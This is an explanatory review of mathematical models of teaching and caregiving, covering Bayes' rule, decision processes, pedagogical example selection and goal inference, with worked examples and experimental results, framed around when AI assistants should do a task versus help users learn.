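# Models of Teaching and Caregiving as Guides for AI Assistance

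## What problem do models of teaching and caregiving address?

Models of teaching and caregiving are mathematical descriptions of how one person decides what to do for another who knows less or can do less. Cognitive scientists build them from probability theory and decision theory, then compare their predictions with what teachers, parents and experimental volunteers do. The learner is the person who receives the help, whether child or adult. The helper may be a teacher, a parent, a friend or an AI assistant. AI assistants have made the subject practical because their designers must decide when an assistant should do a task for the user and when it should help the user learn to do it.

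*When Bayesians take over* (Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) models when a parent stops waiting and takes over a child's task. It starts from a scene like one in which a small child pushes and tugs at the latch of a box without getting it open, while her father sits beside her and could open it in a second.

The father has to work out several things that he can't directly see. The first is what the child wants. She may want the toy inside, or she may be playing with the latch itself, in which case opening the box for her would spoil the game. He also has to judge whether she can open it herself, since two failed tugs might mean that she lacks the strength or that she would succeed on the next try. Another attempt might take only a minute, but it could make them miss a bus if they are in a hurry, and it could end in tears. Finally, he has to consider what the attempt would teach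 her about latches and about whether it is worth continuing to try.

Suppose an office worker pastes a broken spreadsheet formula into a chat window and asks an AI assistant for the corrected version. The assistant faces the same unknowns as the father but has less information, usually only a few lines of text. The worker did ask for help, but a request is weaker evidence of need than it seems. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) cites a review which found that students often fail to seek help when they need it, or keep requesting hints until the answer appears. An assistant that offers help unasked risks interrupting at a bad moment to serve a goal it has guessed wrongly.

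Education researchers call the choice between giving help and withholding it the assistance dilemma, and *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) applies the term to AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues illustrate the dilemma with a mentor whose student keeps asking for solutions to coding problems. The mentor eventually notices that the student is learning only to come back for more, and stops to talk about it. They argue that current AI assistants almost never do this. The comparison is weaker when the user doesn't want to learn. An office worker may never wish to understand spreadsheet formulas, which is a good reason for an assistant to simply fix them.

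### Helping, teaching and caregiving

Helping someone means acting so that they reach a goal they have now. If a father opens a box because his daughter wants the toy inside, he has helped her, and anyone can check this by seeing whether the box is open.

Teaching means acting to change what the learner knows or can do. The father might slowly work the latch of a second box while she watches, leaving her own box shut. *How to learn about teaching* (Kline, 2015) points out that researchers disagree widely about where teaching begins. Some evolutionary accounts count any behavior that evolved because it makes others learn, which includes the behavior of animals that have no concept of teaching. The models in the coming sections mostly concern a narrower case, in which a helper chooses an action for its effect on what the learner believes.

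Caregiving means using one's own resources for a dependent person's good without expecting a return, often to prepare that person to act alone. Gopnik, Levi and Ugolnik (2025), in *Introduction: The Social Science of Caregiving*, stress that care is asymmetrical, since the carer has something the other person lacks, and altruistic, since the carer gives it because the other person lacks it. A father who moves the scissors out of his daughter's reach but lets her keep struggling with a latch is caring for her, though a passer-by might think he is doing nothing. Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Computational Principles of Caregiving*, proposes that caring actions aim to help the person fare well later, when they have to act on their own. In the care of an elderly parent, the aim shifts from building abilities to preserving them.

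Showing a child how to work a latch may get the box open, teach her something and benefit her in the long run. The models become useful when these aims conflict. The conflict is sharpest when the quickest way to achieve an immediate goal leaves the learner no better able to achieve later ones.

### Performance with help and without it

Whether help has worked depends on when someone measures it. Performance during help is how well the learner does while the helper is there, and independent performance is how well the learner does after the help has ended. In an invented example, a girl does ten fraction problems every Friday with her older brother's help and ten similar ones by herself every Saturday.

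| Week | Friday: she solves | Friday: brother supplies | Friday score | Saturday score, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 4 |

In the first week she tries all ten problems and gets six right, and her brother gives her the answers to two of the others. By the third week she hands him nine without trying them. Her Friday scores rise because her brother is good at fractions, while her Saturday scores fall because she has mostly stopped practicing. A parent who sees only the Friday sheets will think the arrangement is working well.

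Psychologists made a closely related distinction decades ago. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as relatively permanent changes that survive disuse and carry over to new settings, and performance as the temporary fluctuations that an observer can measure during or just after practice. Learning can happen with no visible gain in performance. In a 1930 experiment that the paper describes, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. Some rats found no food there until day 11, and before then they made as many errors as rats that never found any. When the food appeared, their errors immediately dropped to about the level of rats that had found food from the start, so they had been learning the maze all along.

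Practicing one thing repeatedly usually raises scores during the session, but spreading the practice out usually helps people retain more. The conditions that produce the most errors in practice also often produce the most learning. People nevertheless tend to treat their practice scores as a reliable guide to what they have learned, so a learner may sincerely say that the help is working when it isn't.

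Liu and colleagues found the Friday-and-Saturday pattern with an AI assistant. In their first experiment, people worked through 12 fraction problems, and some of the participants had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The assisted group did better than the control group on the first 12 but solved only 57% of the last three, against the control group's 74%. The screening rule may have inflated that gap, because participants who could not do fractions could still pass by copying the assistant's answers. A second experiment screened everyone with an unaided pretest, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. Three problems given right after the assistant is removed are a fair test of independent performance, but they can't show whether the loss lasts a week, as it would need to for it to be a loss of "learning"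 in Soderstrom and Bjork's sense.

### The mathematical tools

The father on the floor is uncertain, and Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should shift an uncertain belief. For a hypothesis h and data d,

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) ÷ Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′)

P(h) is the prior, the degree of belief in h before the data arrive. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if h were true. P(h | d) is the posterior, the degree of belief in h after the data arrive. The sum on the right runs over every hypothesis under consideration and makes the posteriors add up to 1.

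Suppose the father thinks his daughter either nearly has the knack, in which case each attempt succeeds with probability 0.4, or doesn't, in which case each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1. He starts at even odds, and she tries and fails. A failure has probability 0.6 under the first hypothesis and 0.9 under the second, so he multiplies each by his starting belief to get 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Dividing 0.30 by the total of 0.75 gives 0.40, so his belief that she nearly has the knack falls from 50% to 40%. A second failure lowers it to about 31%. One failure is weak evidence because even a child who nearly has the knack fails more often than not.

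To decide what to do, he needs utilities as well as beliefs. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is. He chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose opening the box has a utility of 6 if he does it and 10 if she does, with the extra 4 representing what she learns and how pleased she is. Each further attempt subtracts 0.8 for time and frustration. After one failure, the chance that her next attempt succeeds is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.22. If he allows one more try and opens the box himself if it fails, the expected utility is 0.22 × 10 + 0.78 × 6 − 0.8 = 6.08. This is slightly more than the 6 he gets by opening it now, so he waits. After a second failure, the expected utility of another try falls to about 5.97, so he should open the box himself.

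What he should do depends heavily on the values he assigns to the outcomes. If he valued her opening the box at 8 instead of 10, he should open it himself before she has tried even once, even with the same beliefs about her skill.

Real people don't flip from one action to the other at a hair's difference in expected utility. Modelers usually replace "choose the best action" with the softmax rule, which makes better actions more probable without making them certain:

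P(a) = exp(β × U(a)) ÷ Σ exp(β × U(a′))

U(a) is the expected utility of action a, the sum runs over all available actions, and β sets how strongly choices depend on utility. At β = 0, the father picks at random. If the expected utility is 6.08 for waiting and 6 for opening, he waits 52% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 50. An observer who assumes that people mostly choose what serves their goals can also use softmax as the likelihood in Bayes' rule to infer their goals from their actions. Most models of how a helper works out what a learner wants depend on this inference.

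So far the father has looked one attempt ahead. A Markov decision process, or MDP, handles longer chains of choices. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by four parts: a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function T giving the probability of each next state for each state and action, and a reward function R. What happens next depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. A policy assigns an action to every state. The value of a state under the best policy satisfies

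V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s, a, s′) × V(s′) ]

or, in words, the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Near 0, only the immediate reward counts, and a helper with such a γ would open every box at once. Near 1, next month's boxes count almost as much as this one. Ordinary people do seem to look ahead in this way: Sundar, Chandra and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Preparing a learner for an independent future*, found that participants preferred improving a learner's knowledge to getting the task done efficiently, but only when the learner would have a use for the knowledge later.

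An MDP assumes that the decision maker always knows the current state. The father doesn't, because he can't observe his daughter's skill. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, adds a set of observations and the probability of each one given the action and the resulting state. The decision maker acts on a belief state, which assigns a probability to every possible state, and updates it by Bayes' rule. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a corridor of four cells, the third of which is the goal and the only one the robot can recognize. At first it assigns equal probability to the other three. It tries to move east, an action that works nine times in ten and otherwise moves it west, and it does not see the goal. It now assigns probability 0.10 to the first cell and 0.45 each to the second and fourth. Not seeing the goal is evidence that it didn't start in the second cell,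 since from there it would probably have reached the goal.

The father's estimate, which falls from 50% to 40% to 31%, is a belief state of the same kind. A POMDP doesn't separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information. If the father lets the girl try again, she may open the box, and he also sees what she can do. If he opens it himself, he gets the toy out but learns nothing about her. Solving a POMDP exactly takes too much computation for most sizable problems, so modelers either approximate or find a special case, as Shachnai and colleagues did for parents.

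### What a rational model claims

A rational model describes the problem a person faces and the best solution to it. It doesn't imply that the father is actually multiplying probabilities. In *Rational Analysis*, Anderson (2025) sets out the procedure he introduced in 1990: specify the goal, model the environment, assume as little as possible about mental limits, derive the best behavior, compare it with the data, and revise if they disagree. In the vision scientist David Marr's scheme, which Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015) discuss in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, such a model is at the "computational" level, the mental steps are at the "algorithmic" level, and the brain tissue is at the "implementation" level.

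Very different processes can therefore fit the same rational model. The rule "give her two tries, then step in" picks out the same moment as the calculation above, without any arithmetic. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to change the problem. If the latch is stiffer or the morning more rushed, the best moment to step in changes, but a parent following the rule still steps in after two tries. If parents instead change when they step in as the calculation predicts, the model has captured what they are sensitive to, even though their mental process remains unknown.

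Critics mainly object that people are not rational in this sense and that a theorist can invent whatever environment fits the data. In support of the first objection, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in the 1970s that people judging probabilities can neglect base rates, which violates Bayes' rule. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on Bayesian models, defenders reply that those experiments asked for explicit probability judgments, that the models do better on everyday tasks such as sorting objects into categories, and that an ideal solution is still useful because it shows where people depart from it. The second objection seems to me harder to answer in the case of parents, because a theorist can adjust the utilities as freely as the beliefs.

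Anderson acknowledges that most such models lack hard evidence about the environments they assume. Memory research has some, since words recur in *New York Times* headlines in a pattern similar to the pattern of demands his model of memory assumes. The nearest equivalent for a parent's utilities is an experiment that changes what the parent stands to gain and tests whether the parent's behavior changes in response.

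"Rational" here means only that a choice fits the chooser's beliefs and utilities, which can be wrong. *The cognitive science of caregiving* (Gopnik, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) reports data from more than 400 American parents of preschoolers, who often misjudged both what their children could do and what the children would gain from trying, and stepped in unnecessarily. A father who thinks his daughter has a 5% chance of success when she really has a 40% chance will open the box straight away, and his choice will be rational given his estimate. An AI assistant built on the same equations would make the same mistake if it underestimated its users.

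## How does a teacher choose what to show a learner?

When the father opens a second box while his daughter watches, he could flick the latch open as he would if he were alone, or slow down at the point where it sticks. Both are correct ways to open a box, but she would learn more from the slower way. Teachers face the same choice with any set of examples. To convey the idea of even numbers, a teacher could offer 2, 2 and 2, or 2, 18 and 202. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing* (2016), point out that random draws from a finite list of even numbers would produce either set equally often. Yet a learner who saw only the first set would probably conclude that "even number" means the number 2.

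Useful examples rule out the wrong ideas a learner might otherwise form. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) presents a model based on this idea, and much later research on teaching builds on it.

### Two equations that depend on each other

The model has a teacher who knows the correct hypothesis h and a learner who doesn't. The teacher chooses data d, which may be one example or several, according to

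P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

where ∝ means "in proportion to". For every set of examples that is true of h, the teacher works out how strongly the learner would believe h after seeing it, raises that number to the power α, and chooses the set with a probability proportional to the result. The power α expresses how hard the teacher tries to find the best examples. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random among true examples. As α grows, the teacher increasingly picks only the examples that produce the strongest belief. That sounds ideal, but it requires the teacher to know exactly how the learner thinks, and Shafto and colleagues note that a softer choice holds up better when the teacher is slightly wrong about this.

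The learner applies Bayes' rule and uses the teacher's choice probabilities as the likelihood:

P_learner(h | d) = P_teacher(d | h) × P(h) ÷ Σ P_teacher(d | h′) × P(h′)

A learner who follows this rule estimates how likely a helpful teacher would be to pick these examples if h were true. The teacher has to predict the learner's beliefs to choose examples, and the learner has to predict the teacher's choices to interpret them, so neither equation can be solved without the answer to the other.

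One solution is to start with a simple guess and alternate between working out the teacher's choice and the learner's inference until neither changes. Suppose there are only two concepts, which the learner thinks equally likely. Concept 1 contains only a, and concept 2 contains a and b. The teacher may show one example.

One kind of learner assumes that examples are drawn at random from the concept. Concept 1 always yields example a, while concept 2 yields a or b with equal probability. After seeing a, the learner gives concept 1 a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 1/2) = 2/3. After seeing b, the learner knows that the example came from concept 2.

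A teacher with α = 1 takes this learner into account. To teach concept 1, she has to show *a*. To teach concept 2, she can show *a*, which would give the learner a belief of 1/3 in the right answer, or *b*, which would give a belief of 1. She chooses in proportion to those beliefs, so she shows *a* with probability 1/4 and *b* with probability 3/4. A learner who knows this and sees *a* gives concept 1 a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 1/4) = 4/5. The teacher can then take that into account, and so on.

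| Rounds of reasoning about each other | Teacher of concept 2 shows a | Learner who sees a believes concept 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 6/7 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/9 |
| 10 | 1/22 | 22/23 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 |

In the limit, the teacher of concept 2 always shows b, and a learner who sees a is certain of concept 1. This is a fixed point, meaning that another round would change nothing. Since a belongs to both concepts, the example alone can't make the learner certain. The learner also reasons that a helpful teacher with concept 2 in mind would have shown b. The learner approaches certainty faster when the teacher is more determined, which corresponds to a higher α. With α = 2, the learner's probability for concept 1 rises to 10/11 after a single round, while with α = 0 it stays at 2/3 no matter how many rounds follow.

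Some problems have several fixed points. If both concepts contained both a and b, a teacher and learner could agree that a stands for concept 1 and b for concept 2, or the reverse, and either code would satisfy the equations. Shafto and colleagues choose among the fixed points by starting from random sampling, as in the table. Two strangers who started there would never arrive at either code, because nothing about the examples favors one over the other.

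The figure of 2/3 assumes that someone drew the example from inside the concept, which researchers call strong sampling. Under weak sampling, someone picks any object and then says whether it belongs. If a person blindly picked a from a tray holding a and b and reported that it belonged, the learner should stay at 1/2, because that result is equally likely under both concepts.

Like other rational models, this one describes where the reasoning ends up and leaves open how people get there.

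### Rectangles, lines and causes

Shafto and colleagues tested the model with teaching games. In the first, 18 students at the University of Louisville looked at rectangles on a screen and clicked on points that would help someone else guess where each rectangle was. The computer marked each point as inside or outside. The model predicts that a student who picks two inside points will put them in opposite corners, because a learner who expects this can draw the tightest rectangle around them. Outside points should lie just beyond the edge, where they rule out slightly larger rectangles. After an adjustment for area, 87% of the inside points fell in corners and 97% of the outside points fell in the band closest to the rectangle. Without a teacher's help, a learner needs six particular points to be certain of a rectangle, and these could take a long time to turn up by chance.

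Students then played the learner. Those who believed that a teacher had chosen two points inside the rectangle drew rectangles with those points in the corners, and a comparison group did not. This comparison is imperfect because the comparison group picked their own points to ask about, so the groups differed in the examples they had as well as in what they believed about where the examples came from.

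The second experiment fixed that problem. It used 27 cards, each showing a "widget" with a line 8 to 22 millimeters long, and most of the lines were of medium length. Of 28 people who chose three cards to teach the range of lengths, nearly half chose one short, one medium and one long, as the model predicts. Random draws would mostly give three medium ones. Another 84 people saw three cards and rated whether new lines could be widgets. Some were told that a teacher had picked the cards and others that the cards were a random sample, and the researchers varied this story independently of how they had actually picked the cards. People who heard the teacher story drew tighter boundaries around the category. This is the best evidence in the paper that learners reason about the teacher, because the story alone made a difference.

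In the third game, people taught how three invented variables cause one another. They could give the learner two demonstrations, switching on one variable in each. Their choices correlated with the model's predictions at between 0.94 and 0.97. Learners then saw ambiguous evidence. If the teacher switches on the first variable twice and all three come on each time, either the first causes both of the others, or it causes the second, which causes the third. A learner who trusts the teacher should favor the first explanation, because a teacher with a chain in mind would have switched on the second variable to show that it causes the third. People who believed that a teacher had chosen the evidence tended to favor the first explanation.

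Learners didn't always reason as far as the model does. The game also included cases where a variable unexpectedly failed to come on, or came on when it shouldn't have. In those cases, only people who had already played the teacher drew the conclusions the model predicted. Shafto and colleagues suggest that these people had stored the examples they would use for each pattern and could recall them later instead of repeating the back-and-forth reasoning. If that is right, a learner who has never taught a subject may miss much of what a teacher's choices imply.

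The model also reproduces an older result that seems to contradict the rectangle game. In a 1997 study by Avrahami and colleagues, people teaching categories of semicircles, which varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them, mostly avoided examples near the category boundary. Shafto and colleagues get the same preference by assuming that learners can't perceive the semicircles exactly, so a borderline example might seem to belong to the wrong category. The explanation is sensible, but they added the assumption to fit existing data. The rectangle game and the causal games are stronger tests. In the causal games, they held α at 1 throughout and gave every hypothesis an equal prior.

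### What a teacher leaves out

A learner who reads meaning into what the teacher shows will also read meaning into what she leaves out. This saves time if she has shown everything that matters, but if she hasn't, the learner will wrongly conclude that there is nothing more to find.

In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) tested this with a toy made of colored pipes. It squeaked when someone pulled out a yellow tube. It also had a hidden button that turned on a light, a pad that played notes, and a pair of tubes with mirrors inside that showed a reversed image of the child's face. In terms of the a/b example, concept 1 is "it only squeaks", concept 2 is "it squeaks and lights up", a is a demonstration of the squeak alone, and b is a demonstration of both. A helpful adult who knew about the light would have shown it. An adult who bumps the toy by accident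 would produce the squeak alone under either concept, so the accident does not change the child's belief about the light.

The researchers gave the toy to 85 preschoolers at a science museum. In the teaching condition, the experimenter announced that she would show the child how her toy worked, then pulled the tube twice. In the interrupted condition, she did the same and then broke off, saying she had to go write something down. In the naive condition, she said she had just found the toy and made it squeak as if by accident. In the baseline condition, she only looked at it. She then invited every child to play and figure out how the toy worked.

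| Condition | Seconds of play | Kinds of action tried | Share of play spent on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 119 | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted | 180 | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Naive | 133 | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| Baseline | 206 | 6.15 | none shown | 1.15 |

Children in the interrupted condition, which matters most here, heard the same introduction and saw the same friendly adult pull the same tube, but they found nearly twice as many of the other functions. The interruption gave them a reason why the adult hadn't shown those functions, since the adult might have had more to show.

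In a second experiment, with 64 children, some overheard the lesson from a table two meters away. Children whom the experimenter taught directly found an average of 0.50 other functions. Those who watched her teach another child explored almost as little and found 0.75, while those who watched her teach their own parent found 1.31. Another child probably knows about as much as they do, so a lesson that suits that child suits them too, but a lesson for an adult might leave out things adults already know. Bonawitz and colleagues concede that the children may have paid less attention when the pupil was a parent, but those children learned the squeak just as well.

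The children's inference was reasonable but wrong, because the experimenter had deliberately hidden three functions from them. A teacher who showed all four functions would have left the children better off than any amount of play did, so Bonawitz and colleagues don't conclude that adults should stop demonstrating things. They worry about teachers who know only part of a subject, and about subjects where nobody knows everything. They suggest letting the learner investigate first and teaching afterwards.

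Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, tried something close to that with 148 Hungarian preschoolers and a similar toy. In one condition, an adult demonstrated a function and told the child that this was how to play with the toy. In another, the child explored until she found a function herself, and the adult then said the same thing about it. Teaching narrowed later exploration only when the adult had demonstrated the function. The model can explain this, since an adult who comments on what the child finds hasn't selected the evidence. However, the researchers replaced ten children in the two exploring conditions who wouldn't or couldn't find a function, and five passive children in the two demonstration conditions, so the exploring groups may have been slightly keener to explore. Zsoldos and Király also cite work by Yu and colleagues, who found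 that a teacher can direct children to a function by asking a question about it without discouraging them from exploring the rest of the toy.

*Children's sensitivity to automatic behavior relates to pedagogical reasoning* (Bass, Colantonio and colleagues, 2025) is the one clear failure to reproduce the original effect. The study put the task online, with virtual toys and recorded teachers, and analyzed data from 114 children aged three to seven. After a deliberate lesson, 17.8% of the children's clicks went to the function they had seen. The figure was slightly higher after an accidental demonstration, at 20.3%, when the original effect would make it lower. The team, which included Elizabeth Bonawitz herself, treats the result as a failure of the online version, because several earlier experiments had found the effect. One possible reason is that each child played with two toys in turn,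 and a child who had just found hidden functions in the first had grounds to expect some in the second, whatever the teacher showed. The result still makes it risky to assume that the effect carries over to software.

### Signals that a lesson is under way

To make these inferences, a learner has to recognize that someone is teaching. The developmental psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely propose that human infants come prepared to recognize teaching. In their theory of natural pedagogy, infants take certain "ostensive" signals, such as eye contact, the sound of their own name and the sing-song speech adults use with babies, as evidence that what follows is meant for them and worth learning. Infants who notice these signals also expect the information to hold generally, beyond the object in front of them.

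Their best-known evidence comes from a hiding game. An adult repeatedly hides a toy under container A while a ten-month-old watches, and the infant then finds it. When the adult hides the toy under container B in full view, the infant often still searches under A. Psychologists had long attributed this mistake to limited memory or self-control. In a 2008 experiment, Topál and colleagues found that infants made it much less often when the adult hid the toy without the friendly signals. According to the natural pedagogy account, the signals had led the infants to take the game as a lesson that toys belong under A.

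Shafto and colleagues see Csibra and Gergely's account as compatible with their own model. The account describes what a learner expects a teacher to be teaching, which belongs in the prior, while the equations above describe how a teacher selects examples, which belongs in the likelihood. Bayes' rule can combine the two.

They disagree about how much the signals themselves matter. In the pipe-toy experiments, children who received every signal still explored freely if the adult broke off or seemed not to know the toy. Children who received no signals, because the adult was talking to someone else, still treated the lesson as complete if that person was another child. Bonawitz and colleagues conclude that the signals are neither sufficient nor necessary, at least by the age of four. Infants could still depend on them, and four-year-olds may have learned from experience when the signals are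 a poor guide.

### Showing and doing

A father who works a latch is giving a demonstration, and a demonstration consists of actions that also have an ordinary purpose. Ho, Littman and colleagues extended the teaching model to this case. They replaced the examples d with a path j through a Markov decision process and the concept h with a reward function R:

P_showing(j | R) ∝ P_observing(R | j)^α

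The observer on the right-hand side assumes that the demonstrator is simply doing the task, mostly choosing actions that lead to reward, and infers the reward from those actions. The demonstrator then prefers paths that would lead such an observer to the correct reward. The model includes only one round of this reasoning.

The model predicts that people who are trying to show something will sometimes act inefficiently on purpose. In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. One goal was up and to the right of the start, and another was at the lower right. There were two equally long routes to the upper goal, right and then up or up and then right. But a person who goes right first looks for several steps as if they want the lower goal. Half the participants earned money for reaching the goal, and the others earned it if a partner who watched them could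 tell where the goal was. On the trials where the route could reveal the goal, the second group took the more revealing route an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for the first group. The second group also swerved more on the way to the lower goal, which the model had not predicted. Ho and colleagues guess that these participants were trying to make a direct approach look more deliberate.

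In the second experiment, the information to be taught was less visible. Each of three tile colors could be harmless or make the player lose points, and the demonstrator knew which. Of the 58 people analyzed, those who were just doing the task walked straight to the end. Those who were showing it walked over harmless colored tiles even when they could have used plain white ones, and went back and forth between the colored tiles. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others. The two groups earned about the same number of points. The researchers then fed the paths to a standard program for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behavior. It recovered the true rewards more accurately from the people who were showing, even though it assumes every demonstrator is simply doing the task.

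That result is encouraging for anyone who wants to train machines by demonstration, but the tile task is an easy case. Although stepping on a harmless tile twice is odd, it is accurate evidence that the tile is harmless. Many teaching gestures would mislead an observer who took them literally. If the father pulls the latch, shakes his head and pulls it again harder, his daughter may think that every latch needs two pulls. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue in later work that a demonstration depends on a shared understanding that the actor wants to communicate something as well as perform the action, and that this understanding gives a pause, a repetition or an exaggeration its meaning.

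### Choosing what is worth teaching

So far the teacher has known which concept to teach and has only had to pick examples. A parent with ten minutes to spare also has to choose a subject. Sophie Bridgers, Julian Jara-Ettinger and Hyowon Gweon studied how children aged five to seven choose what to teach. In their experiment, described in Stanford News' *Young children have intuitions of great teachers, Stanford researchers find* (2019), each child explored two toys and then chose which one to teach to a friend who would play with the toys later. The toys differed in how fun they were, how hard they were to figure out, or both.

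An earlier conference paper on the project, *Children consider others' expected costs and rewards when deciding what to teach*, describes a model in which the teacher maximizes the learner's utility, counting the reward of a toy and the cost of discovering how it works. As an invented example of why the cost should matter, suppose each toy is worth 10 to the friend once she can work it, and the cost of figuring it out alone is 6 for the hard toy and 1 for the easy one. If the child teaches the hard toy, the friend gets the full 10 from it and 10 − 1 = 9 from the easy one, or 19 in total. If the child teaches the easy toy, the total is 10 + (10 − 6) = 14. How fun each toy is also matters if the friend might run out of time or give up, because the toy she was taught may be the only one she gets to enjoy.

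Across six conditions, the children tended to teach the harder toy and the more exciting one. To choose this way, a child who has already mastered a toy has to remember that it will be hard for someone else, rather than just pick a favorite.

Two of the older children did the opposite and left the hard toy for their friend to explore, explaining that they wanted her to have the chance to solve a difficult problem. Gweon says that researchers can't yet fully explain when people see the effort of learning as a drawback and when they see it as a benefit. Two children are too few to draw a conclusion from, but the gap they point to is serious. A model that always treats effort as a drawback will always recommend sparing the learner, which the father on the floor had reasons not to do.

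### When the assumptions fail

In all these models, the learner knows whether someone is teaching. The line-length experiment also included people who had been misled about this. People who saw randomly drawn cards but believed a teacher had picked them generalized most tightly, because they took the narrow spread of the cards as a deliberate sign of the category's limits. People who saw a teacher's cards but believed they were random generalized most broadly. The model predicts this ordering. In the a/b example, a learner who mistakes a random source for a teacher will be certain of concept 1 on seeing a. If concept 2 is true, half of the random draws are a, so this learner will be certain of the wrong concept half the time.

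Users of AI assistants are often in this position. Suppose the office worker asks how to total a column and gets one formula. If she takes the answer as a lesson, she may conclude that there is no better way, which she would have no reason to think if she took it as a quick fix. The assistant could prevent the mistake by mentioning that other methods exist, which would have the same effect as the experimenter's interruption.

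The models also assume that the teacher is helpful, but people can use the same skill to deceive. In *Controlling the message*, 64 preschoolers chose pairs of blocks either to teach another person a rule or to make that person believe a false one. Of the 32 who were teaching, 20 picked the most informative pair, and of the 32 who were deceiving, 18 picked the most misleading one. A learner who trusts everyone is easy to deceive. Shafto and colleagues suggest that a learner could treat α as unknown and estimate it from the teacher's behavior. In the a/b example, a learner who thinks the source is equally likely to be a perfect teacher or a random one should give concept 1 a probability of 4/5 after seeing a, while a learner who fully trusts the source would be certain of it.

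Children seem to judge their teachers. Bass and colleagues showed 178 children videos of one teacher who gave three pupils identical comments on their drawings and another who gave each pupil a different comment. About 74% said the repetitive teacher wasn't really thinking about the pupils, and 70% preferred to learn from the teacher who varied the comments. Before the analysis, the researchers had removed 67 children who said they would rather learn from a teacher who called a toy bunny a cow. Some of those children were probably not paying attention, but it would be unwise to count on every young learner to discount a bad teacher.

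The hardest assumption to meet is that teacher and learner consider the same hypotheses, with the same priors. The learner might also have in mind a concept 3, containing a and c, that the teacher has never thought of. If the learner assumes random sampling and sees a, the learner now gives concept 1 a probability of only 1/2, while the teacher believes it is higher. Teachers do misjudge what learners believe, and the equations include no step in which the teacher discovers this. They also cover only a single batch of examples, and planning a sequence of lessons is a larger problem. Shafto and colleagues say that the model still has to be extended to learners who meet entirely new concepts.

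A model with a fixed list of hypotheses can represent how a learner chooses among them, but it cannot add a new one. An experiment with 220 children suggests why this matters. In the undergraduate thesis *Flexible Minds in Context*, Sebree (2026) compared a light that came on when an adult pressed a button with one that came on when the adult waved a finger in the air. Children tried more kinds of action after the wave, especially if the adult had said they didn't know how the toy worked. The wave presumably made the children consider possibilities they would not have considered before.

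A teacher and learner may not see the same things. *Show or Tell?* examined this with a cooperative teaching game in which the two players' views could differ. It reports that a mismatch harmed teaching in words more than teaching by demonstration, though demonstrations were worse at conveying fine distinctions. If a father tells his daughter to push the catch on the side of a container, she has to know which part he means. If he pushes it himself, she can see which part it is, but she may not learn that it works only when the lid is fully down.

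## How does a helper infer what a learner wants and knows?

When a father pushes the catch on a container for his daughter, he assumes that she wants it open and doesn't know how the catch works. He has to infer both from what she does.

### Working backward from actions to goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, give an equation for inferring goals. Planning starts from a goal and produces actions. Inverse planning starts from the actions and uses Bayes' rule to recover the goal:

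P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The likelihood is calculated from a Markov decision process in which every step carries a penalty until the person reaches the goal, and the person chooses each step by the softmax rule.

Suppose the girl starts across a tiled floor with a ball four tiles straight ahead of her and a book four tiles ahead and two to the left. She moves one tile at a time, and each step reduces her utility by 1. A step ahead brings her closer to both objects, while a step to the left brings her closer to the book but farther from the ball. With β = 1, the probabilities of her first step are as follows.

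| First step | If she wants the ball | If she wants the book |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Left | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Right | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Back | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Her father starts out thinking she is equally likely to want the ball or the book. When she steps ahead, his belief that she wants the ball rises to 0.71 ÷ (0.71 + 0.44), or 62%. Stepping ahead is an equally efficient way to start toward the book, but a girl who wanted the book could just as well have gone left. If her second step is to the left, his belief that she wants the ball falls to about a quarter. If her first three steps are all ahead, it rises to 81%.

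Baker and colleagues tested the model by showing 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. When the model allowed the goal to change occasionally, its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the average ratings. With a single fixed goal, the correlation was only 0.82, because the model had to treat every change of direction as noise. But a crude rule that picks whichever goal the dot has just moved toward reached 0.96.

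The high correlation is therefore weak evidence for inverse planning. Better evidence comes from the few trials where the model and the crude last-move rule make different predictions. In some mazes, a gap in a wall offered a shortcut to goal B. When the dot went around the wall and its latest moves fitted A and B equally well, viewers rated A nearly twice as likely as B, presumably because a dot heading for B would have used the gap. The last-move rule gave the two goals about equal ratings.

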